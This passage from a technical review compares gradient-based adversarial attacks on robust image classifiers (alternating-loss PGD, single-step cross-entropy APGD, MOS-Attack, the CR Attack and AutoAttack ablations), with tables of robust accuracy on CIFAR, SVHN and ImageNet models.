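A simpler way to vary the loss is to change it partway through the attack. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) divides one 100-step PGD run into two or three equal stages, each of which maximizes a different loss. The first stage starts at the original image, and each later stage starts where the previous one ended. The attack uses a fixed step size of $\epsilon/4$ and no target class.

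They tested it on 25 models. The table gives robust accuracy for five of these.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin | Cross-entropy, then margin | Margin, then DLR | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.47% | 54.21% | 53.45% | 54.23% | 53.41% |
| AWP, CIFAR-10 | 59.05% | 56.93% | 56.47% | 56.94% | 56.42% |
| HYDRA, CIFAR-10 | 59.86% | 58.41% | 57.66% | 58.40% | 57.61% |
| Rice and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 20.89% | 20.42% | 19.33% | 20.42% | 19.32% |
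| Salman and colleagues, ResNet-50, ImageNet | 38.78% | 37.62% | 35.30% | 37.64% | 35.26% |

Cross-entropy followed by the margin loss was stronger than either loss alone on all 25 models. Compared with the better single loss, the combination lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, about 0.8 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet. Following the margin loss with DLR never changed the result by more than 0.06 points.

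Antoniou and colleagues attribute this failure to the similarity of the two formulas. The similarity especially affects the choice of class, because both losses push the search toward whichever wrong class scores highest. Cross-entropy takes every wrong class into account, so using it in a first stage can let another class overtake the leader before the margin loss restricts the search to one class.

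The effect of stage order fits this account. On the 15 CIFAR-10 models, starting with cross-entropy and finishing with the margin loss succeeded on a median of 38 more images than the reverse order. But the order would also matter if cross-entropy had more useful gradients far from an error and the margin loss had more useful ones close to it. Even the reverse order was stronger than either loss alone.

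The paper's motivating example is clearly about the choice of class, although it is presented as a problem with the loss. It has a linear classifier with two inputs and three classes, on which PGD succeeds with cross-entropy and gets stuck with the margin loss. At the original input, class 2 has a slightly higher logit than class 3, by 0.05. But the nearest point where class 2 overtakes the true class is 0.72 away, and for class 3 the distance is only 0.50. The margin loss pursues class 2 and gets stuck for the same reason as in the dog and truck example. (The printed limit of 0.4 is too small for either class. With a limit of 0.6, the example behaves as described.)

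Two further experiments tested whether each stage has to continue from the previous one. In the first, PGD ran for 50 steps with cross-entropy, then restarted from the original image for 50 steps with the margin loss, and an image counted as broken if either run succeeded. This achieved about three quarters of the staged attack's average gain on CIFAR-10. Most of the benefit therefore comes from trying both losses, and the rest from starting the second where the first stopped.

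In the second experiment, the attack maximized a weighted sum of the two losses throughout the run. Even with the better of two weightings chosen for each model, the average gain over the better single loss was only about 0.16 points. Mixing the losses at every step is evidently less effective than using them one after the other.

Antoniou and colleagues also measured the distance between successive search points on three of the models. The distance jumped when the loss changed, which they took as a sign of a more diverse search. But these distances are in input space, and ACG's long steps often left the leading wrong class unchanged. Antoniou and colleagues did not record the leading wrong class before and after the loss changed.

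Ma and colleagues explained the success of the Margin Decomposition attack by imbalanced gradients, but that attack also changes its loss partway through, as the three-loss attack does. With the same step sizes, the three-loss attack was stronger than Margin Decomposition on 13 of 15 CIFAR-10 models, although all three of its losses can suffer from imbalance. Antoniou and colleagues therefore suggest that Margin Decomposition may succeed because it switches losses. This is plausible for the models they tested, but those didn't include Adv-Interp or Bilateral, the defences on which Margin Decomposition had its largest advantage, so imbalance remains the better explanation for those two.

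The three-loss attack was compared only with other untargeted attacks, but results on the TRADES model allow a rough comparison with a targeted one. With a gradually shrinking step size, the three-loss attack reduced the model's accuracy to 53.26% in 100 steps, and to 53.19% with five restarts. Croce and Hein's targeted APGD reduced it to 53.10% in 900 steps, a difference of nine images from the five-restart result.

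### Cross-entropy for a single step

In 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity showed that an attack needs very little cross-entropy to get most of this benefit. The simplest version of their untargeted APGD uses cross-entropy only for the first step and the DLR loss for the rest. Across 12 models, this change typically closed about two thirds of the gap between untargeted APGD with the DLR loss and targeted APGD.

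One step can matter this much because APGD starts with very large steps. In the switching experiment on ACG, the choice of direction also mattered almost only during the earliest, largest steps.

Using the DLR loss for the first gradient and cross-entropy afterwards made the attack much weaker than the reverse order. On one CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 69.55% with the DLR loss first and 67.67% with cross-entropy first.

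The best version's early steps away from the tenth-ranked class are a strange choice, because they also favour the true class. On CIFAR-10 the tenth-ranked class is the least likely, so the steps don't bring the image closer to any plausible error. They stop once most images keep the same tenth-ranked class from step to step. Their small benefit, usually between 5 and 35 images per 10,000, probably comes from moving the search to a different starting point, much as ODI does.

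Al-Najjar and Jelasity also combined each untargeted attack with targeted APGD, counting an image as broken if either succeeded. This shows how much each kind of variety adds to an attack that already has the other. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 for six of the 12 models, all six of them wide residual networks.

| Model | DLR only | Cross-entropy, then DLR (best version) | Targeted APGD | Last two combined |
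|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | 68.23% | 67.44% | 67.29% | 67.25% |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 71.61% | 70.74% | 70.73% | 70.65% |
| CIFAR-100, smaller network | 39.59% | 38.94% | 38.81% | 38.79% |
| CIFAR-100, larger network | 43.92% | 42.88% | 42.70% | 42.67% |
| SVHN | 66.21% | 64.72% | 64.02% | 63.98% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 32.52% | 31.40% | 31.28% | 31.28% |

Adding targeted runs to the improved single run lowered robust accuracy by 0.09 to 0.21 points on five of the models and by 0.74 points on SVHN. Adding the single run to the targeted ones lowered it by at most 0.08 points. The two attacks therefore break nearly the same images, but the targeted runs break a few more. Nobody has explained why adding targeted runs helps more on SVHN.

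This is the clearest recent test of whether a strong attack needs a list of targets, and the answer is mostly no. The targeted attack is still the better choice for an evaluator who wants the lowest robust accuracy, because the single run did not beat it on any of the 12 models.

### Optimising eight losses together

MOS-Attack, short for Multi-Objective Set-based Attack, uses several losses at the same time. Four of its eight losses are well known, including cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR. Computer searches for better loss functions had produced the other four. None of the eight names a target class. The attack keeps $K$ perturbed versions of the same image and changes them together to solve

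$$\max_{x_1, \dots, x_K \in S(x)} \; \min_{i} \; \max_{k} \; L_i(z(x_k), y).$$

For each loss $L_i$, the attack takes the highest score that any version achieves, then tries to raise the lowest of these eight scores. Using several versions lets each specialise, whereas a single version would have to do well on every loss. Guo and colleagues replaced the minimum and the inner maximum with smooth approximations, so that the attack doesn't jump back and forth between losses, and ran 50 steps of APGD on the resulting objective.

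Specialisation was rare. Among the perturbed images that contributed most to the losses, 61.3% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on ImageNet scored well on all eight losses. Increasing $K$ from one to eight broke only 13 to 42 more images on the CIFAR-10 models. Keeping a varied set of perturbed images adds little because the same ones mostly score well across the losses.

The choice of losses made a larger difference. Guo and colleagues compared two sets of three losses on three large CIFAR-10 networks and one ImageNet network. The first set was cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR, and the second came from the computer searches. With $K = 1$ on one of the CIFAR-10 networks, the first set had a success rate of 31.19% and the second had 33.51%, the same rate as all eight losses with five versions.

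The first set did slightly worse than cross-entropy alone on all four networks. Antoniou and colleagues had used the same three losses one after another and got stronger attacks on every model. The models and the rest of the attacks differed, but the difference in results agrees with their own result for weighted sums. Optimising these losses together forces one image to satisfy all of them, while switching between them lets the second loss correct a bad start from the first.

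It is also unclear how much of MOS-Attack's strength comes from using several losses. When Guo and colleagues ran APGD with each of the eight losses separately, one of the four searched losses always did best. The eight separate runs performed about as well as MOS-Attack with five versions, which was ahead on 10 of 17 models and behind on 7. A better loss may therefore explain much of the improvement over cross-entropy. ACG, with a single loss and twice as many steps, was stronger than MOS-Attack on 3 of the 16 models with results for both.

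Other ensembles vary the perturbation set instead of the loss. *DAASH* (2025), published at a conference as *DASH* (2026), combines attacks that measure the size of a change differently, such as by the largest change to a pixel value or by Euclidean length. It learns how much weight to give each attack at each of several stages, and is designed to make adversarial images less noticeable as well as more successful. An improvement from mixing such attacks would be weak evidence about the role of wrong classes, because it could come from differences in the changes the attacks allow.

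### A few targets and a looser limit

One of the strongest results of 2025 came from an attack that does name its targets. In the Constraint Relaxation (CR) Attack, Pan, Wu and colleagues, in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, let the search leave the perturbation set temporarily. The attack works as follows:

1. Run PGD on the image and rank the wrong classes by their probabilities at the point it reaches.
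2. Take the most probable class as the target, return to the original image and climb that class's loss for up to 150 steps.
3. Every 30 steps, halve the step size $\alpha$, which starts at $\epsilon$ and is halved for the first time at once.
4. In each block of 30, allow changes of up to $\epsilon + \alpha$ for the first ten steps and $\epsilon$ for most of the rest. At step 20, shrink the perturbation to $\epsilon - \alpha$ once.
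5. After every step, cut a copy of the image back to the true limit $\epsilon$ and stop if the model misclassifies it.
6. If the run fails, move on to the next most probable class.

With $\epsilon = 8/255$, the limit is 12/255 for the first ten steps, then 8/255, then 4/255 for a single step. In the next block the looser limit is 10/255, and it approaches 8/255 as the attack continues. The idea is that a point just outside the true limit may lie beyond a region where the loss is low, so after the search returns to the perturbation set, it may be at a better point than it could have reached by staying inside.

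The number of targets grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes, so there are roughly two or three on CIFAR-10 and six to ten on ImageNet, depending on the base of the logarithm, which the paper doesn't specify. Ranking the classes on an already attacked image is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that doing so recovers most of what a short list of targets would otherwise miss.

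The CR Attack lowered robust accuracy further than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 RobustBench models. The gains were small, with a median of about ten additional misclassified images on the 30 CIFAR-10 models with published figures. The largest gain was 71 images, on the combined model by Bai and colleagues. ACG and ReACG had both done worse than APGD on that model.

To see what the looser limit contributed, Pan and colleagues ran the attack without it on six top-ranked models. The table gives robust accuracy.

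| Model | AutoAttack | CR Attack without relaxation | CR Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues, first | 73.71% | 73.71% | 73.59% |
| CIFAR-10, Amini and colleagues | 72.08% | 72.12% | 71.85% |
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues, second | 71.59% | 71.61% | 71.42% |
| CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues, first | 42.67% | 42.76% | 42.57% |
| CIFAR-100, Cui and colleagues | 39.18% | 39.27% | 39.13% |
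| CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues, second | 38.83% | 38.85% | 38.67% |

Without the relaxation, the attack succeeded on 12 to 27 fewer images. This left a plain targeted attack on a few classes, which came within nine images of AutoAttack on every model. So the targets, step sizes and restarts together were enough to roughly match AutoAttack, and the relaxation accounts for the full attack's lead. Pan and colleagues did not test the attack without its targets, so the effect of removing them is unknown.

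How much the relaxation helps seems to depend on the rest of the attack. With it added to the APGD component, AutoAttack fooled one model on three more images and another on five more.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether the CR Attack's lead over AutoAttack was due to chance. On one CIFAR-10 network, the CR Attack broke every image that AutoAttack broke and 18 more. They then ran AutoAttack on those 18 images with 100 different random seeds. It failed every time on ten of them and succeeded between 5% and 47% of the time on the other eight. Running AutoAttack repeatedly would therefore remove some of the CR Attack's apparent advantage, but more than half would remain.

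The CR Attack's larger claimed advantage is speed. AutoAttack needed 114.6 and 177.0 hours on one NVIDIA V100 graphics card to evaluate the two highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models. On average over the 105 models, the CR Attack used 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack. Much of the difference in forward passes comes from Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack. On one CIFAR-10 network, the CR Attack used about a sixth as many forward passes and a tenth as many backward passes as targeted APGD alone.

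These counts are hard to reconcile with the published steps. On that network, the attack failed on 67.55% of images. Each of those should have taken at least 150 backward passes for the first target alone, so the average over all images should be at least 101, but the reported average is 62. The program may stop early on hard images, as Adaptive Auto Attack does. If so, part of the reduction in passes comes from early stopping rather than from targets or relaxation.

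### AutoAttack with fewer parts

AutoAttack varies its algorithms as well as its losses and targets. In *Less is more?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured what each component contributes by adding them one at a time and running the ensemble on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table below gives robust accuracy at 8/255, without random starting points. The first three models have no known problem with their gradients, and the fourth model's defence relies on misleading gradients.

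| Components | Wide residual network | Small residual network | Transformer | Misleading gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 71.4% | 61.2% | 59.7% | 35.7% |
| + targeted APGD | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.2% | 24.4% |
| + targeted FAB | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.1% | 24.4% |
| + Square Attack | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.1% | 13.5% |

On the first three models, targeted APGD broke 15 to 36 more images, and the last two components together broke at most one more. Stopping after targeted APGD would have cut the running time on the wide network from 2,449 seconds to 556. Random starting points changed the results by only a few images. But on the fourth model, Square Attack broke another 109 images. An evaluator can leave out the last two components only with good reason to trust the model's gradients.

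Melis and colleagues conclude that combining targeted and untargeted attacks is valuable. But the targets may not account for the whole gain in their experiment, because the second component also changes the loss and takes nine times as many steps.

### One network under nine attacks

Three of the studies report results for the same network, so their attacks can be compared directly. Wang and colleagues trained this network in 2023, and it is the smaller of the CIFAR-10 networks in Al-Najjar and Jelasity's table. The second column shows how many wrong classes each attack targets individually, and the third shows how many gradient steps it takes on an image it fails to get misclassified.

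| Attack | Named targets | Gradient steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | None | 100 | 70.28% |
| APGD, DLR | None | 100 | 68.23% |
| MOS-Attack, one version | None | 50 | 67.75% |
| MOS-Attack, five versions | None | 250 | 67.51% |
| APGD, cross-entropy then DLR (best version) | None | 100 | 67.44% |
| 40 APGD runs, five with each of eight losses | None | 2,000 | 67.33% |
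| AutoAttack | Nine | 1,900 | 67.31% |
| Targeted APGD | Nine | 900 | 67.29% |
| CR Attack | Two or three | Unclear | 67.21% |

The attacks are partly random, so differences of a few images mean little here. For example, Pan and colleagues measured 67.35% for targeted APGD on the same network, six images more than Al-Najjar and Jelasity did.

Every attack that used target classes did better than every attack that didn't, but most of the improvement over DLR alone came from choosing the losses well. The 40 untargeted runs, which Guo and colleagues used to estimate the best possible result from their eight losses, came within four images of targeted APGD's result but took more than twice as many steps. Varying the loss and varying the target class are therefore close substitutes on this network.

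Changing the loss may work because it moves the search to another wrong class, which would make it an indirect way to get the variety that MultiTargeted provides. Or it may help the search climb toward the same class, and separate targets may help mainly because each provides a simpler loss to climb. The margin and DLR losses do not improve on each other, which favours the first explanation, since they are the pair that always pursue the same class. Recording the leading wrong class before and after each change of loss would test this explanation directly with almost no extra computation, because the attacks already compute the logits at every step.
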